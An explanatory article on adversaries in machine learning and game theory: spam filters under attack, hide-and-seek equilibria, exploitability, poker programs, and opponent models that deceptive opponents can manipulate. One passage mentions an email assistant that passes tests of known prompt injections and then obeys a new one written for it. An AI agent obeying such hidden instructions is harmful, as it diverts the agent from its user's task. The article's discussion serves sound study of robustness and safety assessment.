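# Why AI systems may need to model adversaries, and how opponents complicate capability and safety assessments

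## What makes an environment adversarial?

An adversary is a party whose goals conflict with a system's goals and who chooses its actions in response to what the system does. A spam filter faces spammers, a bank's fraud detector faces card fraudsters, and a chess program faces its opponent. Game theory and computer security study adversaries as much as artificial intelligence does. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Adversaries matter more as people give these agents work such as trading, negotiation and network defence, because somebody else may profit from the agents' mistakes.

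An environment is adversarial when it contains opponents who adapt to what a system does, which is different from being difficult. Weather forecasting is very hard, but a storm takes the same track whether or not anyone predicted it, so a forecaster who finds a regularity in storms can go on using it. Fraudsters, however, study the fraud filter and change their behavior to avoid it. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives an example in which fraudsters find out that a huge transaction raises the chance of detection and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. The bank was right that large transactions were suspicious, but this knowledge lost its value because the bank acted on it.

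The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Progress and Entropy*, drew the same distinction using two devils. The Augustinian devil is mere disorder, which may take all of a scientist's resources to understand but does not change its ways once understood. The Manichaean devil wants to win, keeps its policy secret, and changes the policy when anyone begins to see through it. Wiener added that a physicist's success depends on their best moments, because nature does not take advantage of their bad days, while a chess player's depends on their worst, because the opponent is ready to punish a single mistake. An average score is therefore a much poorer guide to the chess player's prospects.

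### Why the future stops resembling the past

Most machine learning assumes that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that every example in training, testing and use is a separate draw from one unchanging source. If that holds, the error rate on held-back data is a good estimate of the error rate in use, so a filter that misclassifies 2 percent of test messages will misclassify about 2 percent of next month's. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that attackers break both parts of this assumption. They send unusual inputs, such as a stop sign altered to fool an image classifier, so the examples no longer come from the same source. Once they find an input that works, they can send it every time, so the draws are no longer independent and the filter's error rate can rise from 2 percent to 100 percent without any change to the filter.

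Cross-validation, a standard way to estimate accuracy, does not account for adversaries. It splits the collected data into parts, then repeatedly trains on some and tests on the rest. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that this method assumes the data in use will follow the same distribution as the design-stage data, and an adaptive attacker violates that assumption.

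In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured how much an adversary can weaken a spam filter. Their filter scored each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocked messages whose total score passed a threshold. On a collection of mailing-list messages, it missed 94 of 481 spams. They then simulated a spammer who knew the scores and could add up to 20 words to a message, choosing the ones most typical of legitimate mail. The filter missed all 481 spams, although each still contained its whole original text.

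Some learning methods allow for change over time, or "concept drift", but Dalvi and colleagues object that these methods do not allow the change to depend on the classifier itself. If D is the distribution of cases that a system meets, then D is constant under the i.i.d. assumption and depends on the date under drift. Once people respond to the system, it becomes D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses this notation for any model whose deployment shifts the data, and counts adversarial attacks as one case. Any improvement to the model changes θ, and so changes the cases it will face. An adversary moves those cases towards whatever the model handles badly, and may send only inputs that exploit a weakness seen once in a million test inputs.

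Retraining on the new data does not necessarily end the contest. When Dalvi and colleagues let a spam filter and a spammer take turns adapting, the two never reached a stable outcome. The spammer added innocent words, which the filter then learned to treat as signs of spam. After the spammer dropped them, the filter began to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

### Two-place hide-and-seek

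The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article describes a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10 percent chance of death by falling rocks, and one carries a 20 percent chance of a cobra bite. Given only these risks, the traveller should take the safe bridge. The article then makes the traveller a fugitive, with an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank at a bridge of her choosing. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so she will wait there. That makes the rocky bridge look better, but she can work that out too, and the same is true of the bridge with cobras. Any good reason for the fugitive to choose a bridge is also a reason for the pursuer to wait there.

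Hide-and-seek with two places is about the smallest game that has this problem. A hider chooses place A or place B, and a seeker decides where to look without seeing the choice. If the places match, the seeker gains 1 and the hider loses 1; otherwise, the hider gains 1 and the seeker loses 1. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Economists call it matching pennies, and *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses it in matches of 50 rounds to test language models.

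A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions, such as "always hide in A". A randomised, or "mixed", strategy gives each action a probability, for example 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The best response to a strategy is the one that scores highest against it. If the hider uses A 70 percent of the time, the seeker's best response is to look in A every time, which scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round.

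An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own alone. Hide-and-seek has none in which both sides make a fixed choice: if the places match the hider would rather move, and if they differ the seeker would. With randomising there is exactly one. Let the hider use A with probability q and the seeker look in A with probability p. The seeker's average gain per round is

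p(2q − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − 2q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If q is above one half, the seeker does best with p = 1, but the hider's best response to p = 1 is q = 0, so the two strategies are not in equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out q below one half and any p other than one half. At p = q = 1/2, both brackets are zero, so both players earn zero on average and neither can change that alone. The hider can safely announce the 50/50 strategy in advance, because the probabilities do not reveal the next choice. The 70/30 hider cannot do so safely, because an opponent who knows the strategy can win an average of 0.4 per round. That 0.4 is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses, compared with equilibrium play, to the opponent best suited to beat it.

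Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, notes that random tax audits and unannounced sales work on the same principle. Foster also uses a lopsided version of the game, in which the answer is no longer 50/50 for both sides. In hide-and-seek terms, the seeker earns 1 for a miss, 2 for finding the hider in B, and k for finding the hider in A. The hider earns 2 for escaping and 1 otherwise. With k = 2, both sides choose A and B equally often. When k rises to 8, the seeker still looks in A half the time in equilibrium, despite the larger payoff there, but the hider uses A only one time in eight. Looking in A then earns the seeker 8 × 1/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 1.875 on average, and looking in B earns the same, 1 × 1/8 + 2 × 7/8 = 1.875. The seeker's probabilities stay equal because the hider's payoffs have not changed, and the hider gains nothing by favouring one place only if the seeker checks both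 equally often. Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's incentives, so an agent that knows only its own payoffs cannot work out its own probabilities.

### Opponents who react during play

Over many rounds, it matters whether the opponent responds to what the system does. An oblivious adversary fixes its plan in advance, while an adaptive adversary reacts to the system's earlier actions. For example, an oblivious hider lists fifty hiding places before the first round and follows the list even if it keeps losing, while an adaptive hider watches where the seeker looks and chooses its next place accordingly. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the difference formally. A player's loss in a given round depends only on the player's action in that round if the adversary is oblivious, but can depend on all the player's actions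 so far if the adversary is adaptive.

This affects what we can conclude from a record of past play. Learning theorists usually score a player by regret, which is the player's loss minus the loss the best alternative would have suffered against the same opposing moves. That comparison makes sense against the hider who follows a card, because a seeker who had looked in A every time would have faced the same fifty hiding places. An adaptive hider would have noticed and moved. Arora and colleagues give an extreme example in which the adversary responds only to the player's opening move. It imposes the maximum loss in every later round after one opening, whatever the player does next, and no loss after any other. A player who chooses the bad opening loses every remaining round but still has zero regret, because no other action in those rounds would have done better.

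Their replacement, policy regret, measures how much better the player would have done by following the alternative from the start, with the adversary reacting to that. This standard is much harder to meet, and Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every adaptive adversary. An algorithm can guarantee this if the adversary remembers only a limited number of past actions.

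For security, Goodfellow focuses on who moves first. If the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. This happened with text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots. The puzzle-makers were in the attacker's position because they committed first, and by 2013 software could read their puzzles. Goodfellow calls the defender's problem extremely difficult when the defender commits first and the attacker responds, which is the position of anyone who releases a product.

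### Enemies, competitors and people who adjust

Many people respond to a system without wanting it to fail, so treating them all as opponents would be a mistake.

An adversary gains from the system's losses, but few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum, with one side gaining precisely what the other loses. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who gains only if the system mistakes them for a particular person with access, not for a random stranger. Dalvi and colleagues observe that spammers will not disguise a message so heavily that it stops selling the product. Treating such adversaries as zero-sum is a cautious simplification, since it prepares the system for someone who would accept any loss to hurt it.

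A competitor wants something that the system's owner also wants. A rival shop cuts its prices to win customers, and the other shop's losses are a side effect. Competitors are adversaries to the extent that their goals conflict, but they also share some interests, such as avoiding a price war.

Some people merely adjust to a rule. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who responds in whatever way gains the most after subtracting the cost of changing. Borrowers who work on their credit scores are in the Contestant's position. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the firm sees an applicant's score but not whether the applicant can repay. Some applicants raise only the score, while others also become better borrowers, which a lender should welcome.

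A system's predictions can change the data it encounters even when nobody is trying to influence it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the examples of traffic forecasts, which alter traffic, and crime forecasts, which alter where police go and may deter the crime. The data shift as they do under attack, so the i.i.d. assumption fails here too. But drivers who avoid a predicted jam are not looking for the forecaster's weak points, and the forecaster can reasonably aim for a model that fits the traffic resulting from its forecasts. That aim is much less realistic against a determined enemy, who has reason to search for any remaining error.

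### What the agent needs and what its assessor needs

An opponent model is an agent's estimate of what another party will do, believes or wants, which the agent uses to choose its own action. It can be as simple as a count of past hiding places. In Xie and colleagues' account of hide-and-seek, the agent forecasts the opponent's next action from earlier rounds and then picks the best response, so a seeker chooses the place the opponent is likelier to pick and a hider chooses the other one. Dalvi and colleagues built an opponent model into a second spam filter, which accounted for the possibility that an innocent-looking message was disguised spam. Against the spammer who added words, it missed 93 of 481 spam messages, about as few as the plain filter had missed when no spammer interfered, and it blocked no legitimate mail. However, the test conditions favored the filter, because it had the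 spammer's exact costs and the spammer did not take the new filter into account.

Anyone assessing a system before or during its use needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and budget they have. Biggio and colleagues describe attackers by goal, knowledge and capability, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks along similar lines. An error rate under attack means little without a threat model. For example, the spammer who could add 20 words got all 481 spams past the plain filter, while one who could add 200 characters got 477 through. A spammer who could only swap words for synonyms got 408 past a slightly different version of the filter.

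Opponents complicate both capability and safety assessments. A capability assessment measures what a system can do, such as how many computer networks it can break into, and the result may change a good deal if somebody is defending those networks. A safety assessment is a judgement, based on tests and argument, of how likely a system is to cause or permit harm. Some of these tests use prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. An email assistant may pass a test of known injections and then obey one that an attacker wrote specifically for it.

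What does an agent need to know about its opponents, and when does acting on that knowledge work better than a safe strategy like 50/50? And what does an assessor need to know about opponents who may not have tried anything yet, before a score or a clean test record is good evidence of how the system will do against them?

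## When does an agent gain by modelling its opponent?

A capable agent does not always need to model its adversaries. A tic-tac-toe program can play perfectly without knowing anything about its opponent. It can search every possible sequence of moves from the current position and pick a move that leads to the best result still available. *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments* (Borghetti, 2008) uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a game that a player can solve this way whatever policy the opponent follows.

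An agent facing an opponent has three main options. It can predict what the opponent will do and play the best response. It can play a strategy that is safe against every opponent, such as choosing between two hiding places at random with equal odds in hide-and-seek. Or it can learn by self-play, which means playing many games against copies of itself, and then use the resulting policy against everyone without forming a separate estimate of the opponent. These options overlap in practice, since self-play is also the usual way to find a safe strategy in a large game.

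### What a prediction is worth in hide-and-seek

A seeker who always looks in place A earns 0.4 per round against the hider who uses A 70 percent of the time, compared with 0 for a seeker who chooses between A and B 50/50. But if the hider notices and moves to B, the seeker who always looks in A loses 1 per round. The seeker can compromise by looking in A with probability w and choosing 50/50 otherwise. This earns 0.4w per round while the hider keeps its habit and loses w per round once the hider has moved to B.

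Suppose the hider still plays 70/30 with probability c, and otherwise always uses B. The seeker's average gain per round is then

0.4wc − w(1 − c) = w(1.4c − 1).

This is positive only if c is above 1/1.4, or about 71 percent. (Against a 90/10 hider the threshold is about 56 percent, because the seeker has more to gain.) Since w multiplies the whole expression, an intermediate w is never best. A seeker who is more than 71 percent sure should always look in A, and a less confident one should stay at 50/50.

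Fourteen As in twenty rounds suggest a 70/30 hider, but a 50/50 hider produces at least fourteen about 6 percent of the time. Mistaking a 50/50 hider for a 70/30 one doesn't by itself lower the seeker's average payoff, because every seeker strategy averages 0 against a 50/50 hider. A hider who fakes the habit is more dangerous. While the seeker is still playing 50/50, the hider averages 0 wherever it hides, so it can choose A fourteen times out of twenty without lowering its average payoff, then switch to B when the seeker starts to expect A.

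Exploitability puts a number on this danger. In a two-player zero-sum game, let v be the value of the game, which is what the agent earns on average when both sides play equilibrium strategies. Let u(s, t) be what the agent's strategy s earns on average against the opponent's strategy t. The exploitability of s is

max over t of [v − u(s, t)].

Hide-and-seek has a value of 0, so the seeker's compromise has exploitability w. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) called a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. They asked what happens when an agent meets an opponent it cannot model, and pointed out that many modelling methods could then do arbitrarily badly.

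Exploitability is a limited measure because it does not account for how likely the worst opponent is to appear. Davis (2015) notes extensive evidence that it can correlate poorly with results against actual opponents. For example, a strategy with one large weakness may win more than one with several small weaknesses if opponents find only the small ones.

### Hedging a model in poker

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007) measured how badly a best response can do when the model behind it is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling used two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. For each of seven poker programs, they typically recorded 5 million hands, counted how often the program chose each action in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. They then played every response against all seven programs and an eighth that approximated equilibrium play.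 They counted winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale.

The best responses did very well against their targets. A60, a program from a failed attempt to build an exploitive player, lost 2,170 per hand to the response built for it, but only 93 to the near-equilibrium program. However, that response lost to all seven of the other programs. A60 was a weak player, but the best responses to the other six programs all lost to it. Even small errors in the model reduced winnings. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the best response to the first won 30 percent less against the second than the second's own best response did.

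Johanson and colleagues' remedy is the restricted Nash response, which allows for errors in the model. The agent computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model on a fraction p of the hands and can do anything on the rest, then plays its own side of that equilibrium. At p = 0 this is ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. By raising p, the agent accepts more risk in return for more profit. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any p above 0, the resulting strategy earns at least as much against the modelled opponent as any strategy of equal or lower exploitability.

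In hide-and-seek this gives the same answer as the calculation above. Up to p = 5/7, the hider can cancel out its forced 70/30 rounds by choosing B more often in the free ones, so the seeker should play 50/50. Above 5/7 the hider has too few free rounds to do this, and the seeker should always look in A. Poker allows compromises because profit does not rise linearly with risk. Johanson and colleagues found that they could cut exploitability dramatically while giving up only a little of the profit against the model. This is presumably because a poker strategy covers a huge number of situations, so the agent can take the opportunities that add little risk and pass up those that add a lot.

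The table gives some of the results, with p set so that each restricted Nash response had an exploitability near 100. PsOpti4, an early near-equilibrium program, was much harder to exploit than A60.

| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Average against all eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −129 |
| Restricted Nash response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 39 | 43 |
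| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | −17 | 582 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 36 | 93 | 56 |

Hedging removed most of the losses, but it cut the winnings against A60 by almost three quarters. The hedged response to PsOpti4 also averaged less than the near-equilibrium program, which did not model any opponent. An agent that cannot tell which opponent it will meet can therefore do worse with a hedged model of the wrong one than it would without a model.

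The guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. Johanson and colleagues computed exploitability in a simplified version of poker, so the true figure in the full game may differ. The guarantee also limits the loss per hand, not per match, so an opponent who could take the full 100 on every hand would win 1,000 small bets over 10,000 hands. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) still uses this kind of allowance. Its agent starts from a strategy with a known worst case and has a fixed budget for falling below it. The budget applies even to strategies that the agent plays only to learn about the opponent.

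### Gambling only with winnings

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm wanted a stricter guarantee, under which the agent's expected payoff never falls below the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) recounts that Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without putting that value at risk, then disproved the conjecture in 2015. Their method relies on "gifts". An opponent makes a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent, which lets the agent earn more than the value of the game without risk. The agent keeps a running total of the gifts and plays a best response to its model only when that response's exploitability is no larger than the total, so it risks only what it has gained from gifts.

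Plain hide-and-seek contains no gifts, because the hider earns 0 on average against a 50/50 seeker wherever it hides. A seeker who followed this method would therefore never leave 50/50, even against a hider who used A every time. If the game had a third place, C, where the hider lost 1 wherever the seeker looked, a hider who used C would give the seeker a gift of 1. The seeker could then risk that 1 by looking in A in the next round. If the hider were in B, the seeker would be back to zero and would return to 50/50. Poker offers many such gifts, such as when a player folds a hand that cannot lose.

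The method requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute for the largest games. Two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have, contains about 10^161 decision points. Jeary and Turrini adapted the method to agents that have only an approximate equilibrium. Their version measures gifts against the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy instead of the value of the game. It guarantees that exploitation will not lower this worst-case payoff, so the guarantee is weak if the starting strategy is poor.

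An agent that can accept a small fixed loss does not have to wait for gifts. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) combine a safe strategy with a learning algorithm that adjusts to the agent's own results. The learner starts with a tiny share of the decisions, about 1 in 235 for a 10,000-round match of hide-and-seek. Whenever the safe strategy appears to be doing much worse than some alternative, the learner restarts with its share doubled, so eight doublings would give it full control. Müller and colleagues prove that the expected loss over the whole match stays below a constant, which is 2 points in hide-and-seek, however long the match lasts. Against a hider who sticks to 70/30, the winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

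The proof requires a safe strategy that uses each available action some of the time, as 50/50 does. The limit on losses holds against any hider, but the guarantee of winnings holds only against an oblivious one, whose plan does not react to the seeker. An adaptive hider could stop the seeker from profiting but could not, on average, take more than the 2 points.

### How Libratus and Pluribus beat professionals

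In January 2017, a program with no models of individual players beat four of the best specialists at two-player no-limit hold'em, even though poker players talk constantly about reading their opponents. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University had built the program, Libratus, in three parts. The first was a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the game. To compute it, an algorithm repeatedly played against itself and shifted towards the actions it would have done better to take, a process that approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The second part computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of each hand during play, taking into account the exact amount the opponent had bet.

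The third part used data about the opponents. The professionals tried unusual bet sizes, looking for amounts that the blueprint handled badly, and Libratus computed better responses to the sizes they found. It used their behaviour to decide which weaknesses in its own strategy to fix, and did not estimate how often a particular professional bluffed. According to the Communications of the ACM, the professionals' basic strategy was to find weaknesses in Libratus, and these fixes defeated that strategy.

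Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus beat the four professionals by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Libratus finished ahead of each professional, and the overall result was statistically significant at the 99.98 percent level.

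In 2019 Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which played six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned its blueprint strategy by self-play, without data from human games, and did not adjust to its opponents' habits. When it planned ahead, it assumed that each opponent might continue with the blueprint or with one of three versions of it, biased towards folding, calling or raising. This is a kind of opponent model, but Pluribus used the same one for every opponent. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another test, one professional at a time faced five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands.

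These matches show that an agent can beat excellent human players without modelling them individually, though it might have won more by modelling them. In Johanson and colleagues' experiment, the near-equilibrium program won only about 4 percent as much from A60 as the best response did. Top professionals make smaller and less regular mistakes, so Libratus probably gave up much less by ignoring theirs. It also avoided the risk of relying on a bad model against players skilled at misleading opponents.

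### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit model is a separate estimate of the opponent, such as a table of how often a poker opponent raises with each kind of hand. In an implicit model, the agent's beliefs about its opponents are built into its policy or into the way it chooses among policies.

Johanson and colleagues built an agent of the second kind. They prepared counter-strategies to four programs and used a selection rule that favoured whichever counter-strategy was winning most in the current match, without predicting the opponent's individual actions. In 1,000-hand matches against two programs it had not prepared for, the agent with restricted Nash responses won more than the near-equilibrium program. An agent that chose among pure best responses did poorly against the same two programs because all its strategies were brittle.

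A policy learned by self-play also rests on the assumption that opponents will behave somewhat like the agent's training partners. The agent can play badly against an opponent with a very different style, and Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to weak players in this way.

Explicit opponent models also take computing time. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) compared two planning methods in a simple war game in which each side moves forces around a map. The first, a rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm, makes random changes to a plan for its own side and keeps those that improve it. The second, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a branching tree of possible moves and can include the opponent's moves by assuming the opponent searches as it does. Each method could try only 50 plans per decision, which took about one or two milliseconds.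 Adding an opponent model roughly doubled that time.

Goodman and Lucas then gave the planners a model with fixed rules about the odds at which an enemy would attack or retreat, and varied how accurate those rules were. The evolutionary planner was much more sensitive to errors. The tree search generally did better with a model, even an inaccurate one, than without. For an unknown opponent and a small computing budget, they recommend running the evolutionary planner with no explicit model and letting the tree search handle the opponent's moves inside its own tree. How accurate a model must be therefore depends partly on the planner that uses it.

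### Where equilibrium play stops being safe

The case for ignoring the opponent is that in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against anyone. This guarantee no longer holds when there are more players or when the payoffs aren't zero-sum, as when players share interests.

Consider a game in which three players each choose A or B, and if one of them differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, because anybody who changes alone becomes the odd one out. Everyone choosing B and everyone choosing at random are also equilibria, and all three give each player 0 on average. Now suppose two of the players have settled on B, either by conspiring or because both fell into the same habit. If the third plays A, as in the first equilibrium, it loses 2 in every round. If it chooses at random, it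 loses 1 on average. It would lose nothing by playing B, but it can learn to do so only by watching the other two.

Pluribus therefore had no guarantee like the one that supported Libratus, and the evidence that it plays well comes from its matches. Six-player poker may be a favourable case, because its rules forbid cooperation and give players few legitimate ways to gang up on someone. Pluribus's results would be weak evidence about a game built on alliances.

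In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium strategy is also its safe strategy, but the two can differ when the payoffs are not zero-sum. In Foster's lopsided hide-and-seek, the seeker earns 8 for finding the hider in A, 2 for finding it in B and 1 for a miss. The seeker's equilibrium strategy is to look in each place half the time, which earns 1.875 on average at equilibrium. But the hider loses nothing by always using B against this strategy, and the seeker's average would then fall to 1.5. If the seeker looks in A only one round in eight, it averages 1.875 wherever the hider goes.

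The seeker needs only its own payoffs to find the safe strategy. If it doesn't know the hider's payoffs, it has to estimate them to find its equilibrium strategy, and that estimate is already an opponent model. The safe strategy can also be very pessimistic. If the hider noticed that the seeker rarely checked A, it would move there, and a seeker that predicted the move would earn 8 per round instead of 1.875.

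Prediction is even more valuable when players share interests. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, but the drivers crash if they follow different ones. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players form and break alliances, has the same problem on a larger scale. Farina (2023) describes learning methods that use a model of the player to produce strong strategies compatible with how humans play, and reports that these methods were a key component in training an AI for the game. For two-player games that are not zero-sum, *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, proposes a compromise similar in spirit to the restricted Nash response. The agent sets how confident it is in its prediction and how much risk it will tolerate, and the method balances the best response to that prediction against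 a worst-case guarantee.

### When to model and when to refrain

An agent needs to model its opponent when no safe strategy earns enough for the agent's goals. This can happen even in a two-player zero-sum game if the prize depends on rank. Borghetti gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors tournament. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time has an expected score of 0 against everyone, so if all the players do this, their ranking is pure luck. To come first reliably, a player has to predict the others, which is possible only if some of them are predictable. In the programming contests described in *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, the top programs won close to 80 percent of their matches. A program that chose at random would win about half of the matches that weren't drawn.

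When a safe strategy is good enough, an agent doesn't need a model of its opponent, but it may still benefit from one, especially if the opponent makes large mistakes, repeats them often and adapts slowly. Borghetti suggests calculating in advance the most a model could be worth, based on what the agent would earn if an oracle revealed the opponent's policy or next action. If the oracle would add little, the agent can do without a model. In hide-and-seek, knowing the hider's next action would be worth 1 per round against any hider. Knowing the hider's policy would be worth 0.4 per round against the 70/30 hider and nothing against a 50/50 hider.

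An opponent model can hurt an agent that trusts it more than the evidence supports. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) warn against treating the opponent's strategy as a single best estimate, because the true strategy is very unlikely to match it exactly. The risk is greatest when the agent has seen few rounds, or when the opponent can fake a habit at little loss, as the hider can against a 50/50 seeker.

The stakes also need to be fairly even from round to round. The guarantees in this area concern average earnings and assume that gains in some rounds can offset losses in others. A poker program can test whether an opponent folds too often because a wrong guess loses it some chips. An agent that guards a company's payments may profit from a thousand correct predictions and still lose everything the first time an attacker exploits it.

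## How can an agent model an opponent who is modelling it?

An agent builds its opponent model from the opponent's past actions. An opponent that knows how the agent does this can choose its actions partly to influence the model. Many of the methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018) assume that the opponent's behaviour stays the same throughout, but an opponent that is also modelling the agent has good reason to change its behaviour.

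### Counting past moves

The simplest method is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. The agent counts how often the opponent has taken each action, then plays the best response to those frequencies as if they were a fixed mixed strategy. A seeker who has seen the hider choose A 14 times and B 6 times therefore looks in A. If both sides of a two-player zero-sum game use fictitious play, the long-run frequencies of their actions converge to an equilibrium.

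The method fails against an opponent who keeps the same count. Suppose the seeker looks in A whenever the counts are tied. Starting from 14 As and 6 Bs, the hider can choose B nine times in a row, because the seeker will look in A until B pulls ahead. After that, the hider alternates between A and B, always choosing the place where the seeker won't look. The seeker loses every round, but because the hider's totals now never differ by more than one, the hider looks like a harmless 50/50 player by frequency alone.

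The seeker could detect the alternation by keeping one count for rounds that follow an A and another for rounds that follow a B. But the number of counts grows exponentially with the number of past rounds they depend on. A round of hide-and-seek has four possible outcomes, so a seeker who uses the last five rounds needs 4^5 = 1,024 estimates, and most of those five-round histories would never occur in a 50-round match. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that search for the shortest stretch of history that still predicts well. These methods find patterns faster, but they don't help against an opponent who can run the same calculation, because that opponent can predict any choice that the history fully determines.

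### Weighing types of opponent

Counting from scratch is also slow. An agent that already has some idea of whom it might meet can start from a list of opponent types, where each type is a complete rule giving the probability of every action after any history. The agent assigns each type a prior probability. After each action it multiplies the type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

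P(type | actions) = P(actions | type) × P(type) / P(actions).

Suppose a seeker considers three types of hider, who hide at A 70, 50 or 30 percent of the time, and then sees a hider choose A four times and B once.

| Type of hider | Prior | Probability of the observed rounds | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70% of the time | 0.25 | 0.0720 | 0.0180 | 0.51 |
| A 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 | 0.45 |
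| A 30% of the time | 0.25 | 0.0057 | 0.0014 | 0.04 |

The seeker averages the three types' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, and expects A next with probability 0.59, so it looks in A and expects to gain 0.19. Five rounds have doubled the probability it assigns to the 70/30 type. Albrecht and Stone consider this speed the method's main advantage, provided the list of types includes the true one or something close to it.

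If none of the agent's candidate types matches the opponent, the agent may never find out, because posteriors measure only how well the types do relative to one another. Suppose the hider is really repeating a fixed cycle of four As and a B. After 100 rounds, the seeker will favour the 70/30 type over the 50/50 type by about nine million to one, although the hider isn't choosing at random and the seeker could win every round by following the cycle. Albrecht and Stone therefore recommend that agents also test each model on its own, by checking whether the observed actions are plausible if the model is true, and fall back on a safe strategy if the model keeps failing.

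Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian players give some probability to everything that can actually happen, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches equilibrium. But later theorists showed that in some games, players cannot both predict correctly and respond optimally to their predictions. Hide-and-seek roughly illustrates why. A seeker searches where they expect the hider to be, but a hider who predicts this will hide somewhere else, so the seeker's prediction will be wrong.

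### Feeding the model a false pattern

Anyone who knows a Bayesian agent's list of types can manipulate the agent. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated this with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. The receiver accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing.

The receiver considered two kinds of sender. One makes random offers, so the receiver gains nothing by rejecting them. The other wants to keep as much as it can but raises its offer after a rejection, so the receiver should refuse low offers until the sender stops improving them. When the sender was one of these two kinds, the receiver quickly worked out which and did well.

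Alon and colleagues then introduced a sender that could simulate the receiver's beliefs. It opened with a high offer, which a self-interested sender on the receiver's list would almost never make, so the receiver concluded that the offers were random. The sender then cut its offers sharply. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, the low ones did not surprise the receiver, which kept accepting them for eleven rounds. The deceptive sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the sender wanted to keep.

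Their remedy resembles the test that Albrecht and Stone recommend. The receiver checks whether the offers and its own earnings match what it would expect given its beliefs. A random sender could make any one low offer, but a long run of them would be untypical. When the mismatch grows too large, the receiver stops relying on its model and switches to a defensive policy, which may mean refusing to keep playing and giving up some earnings. It doesn't need to understand the deception to do this. In simulations of this game and a zero-sum game, the mechanism reduced exploitation and led to more equal outcomes. A sender that knows about the mechanism can still plan around it, but has fewer ways to exploit the receiver.

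### "I think that you think"

An agent can also predict an opponent by reasoning from the opponent's point of view. Suppose hiders usually choose A. A level-0 hider follows this habit. A level-1 seeker therefore looks in A, a level-2 hider expects this and hides in B, a level-3 seeker looks in B, and a level-4 hider goes back to A. The table shows the seeker's gain per round.

| | Level-0 hider (uses A) | Level-2 hider (uses B) | Level-4 hider (uses A) |
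|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 seeker (looks in A) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Level-3 seeker (looks in B) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The level-3 seeker loses every round to a hider who is not thinking at all, just as the level-1 seeker loses every round to a level-2 hider. Deeper reasoning helps only if the opponent has reasoned almost as deeply, so the seeker also needs to estimate the hider's level.

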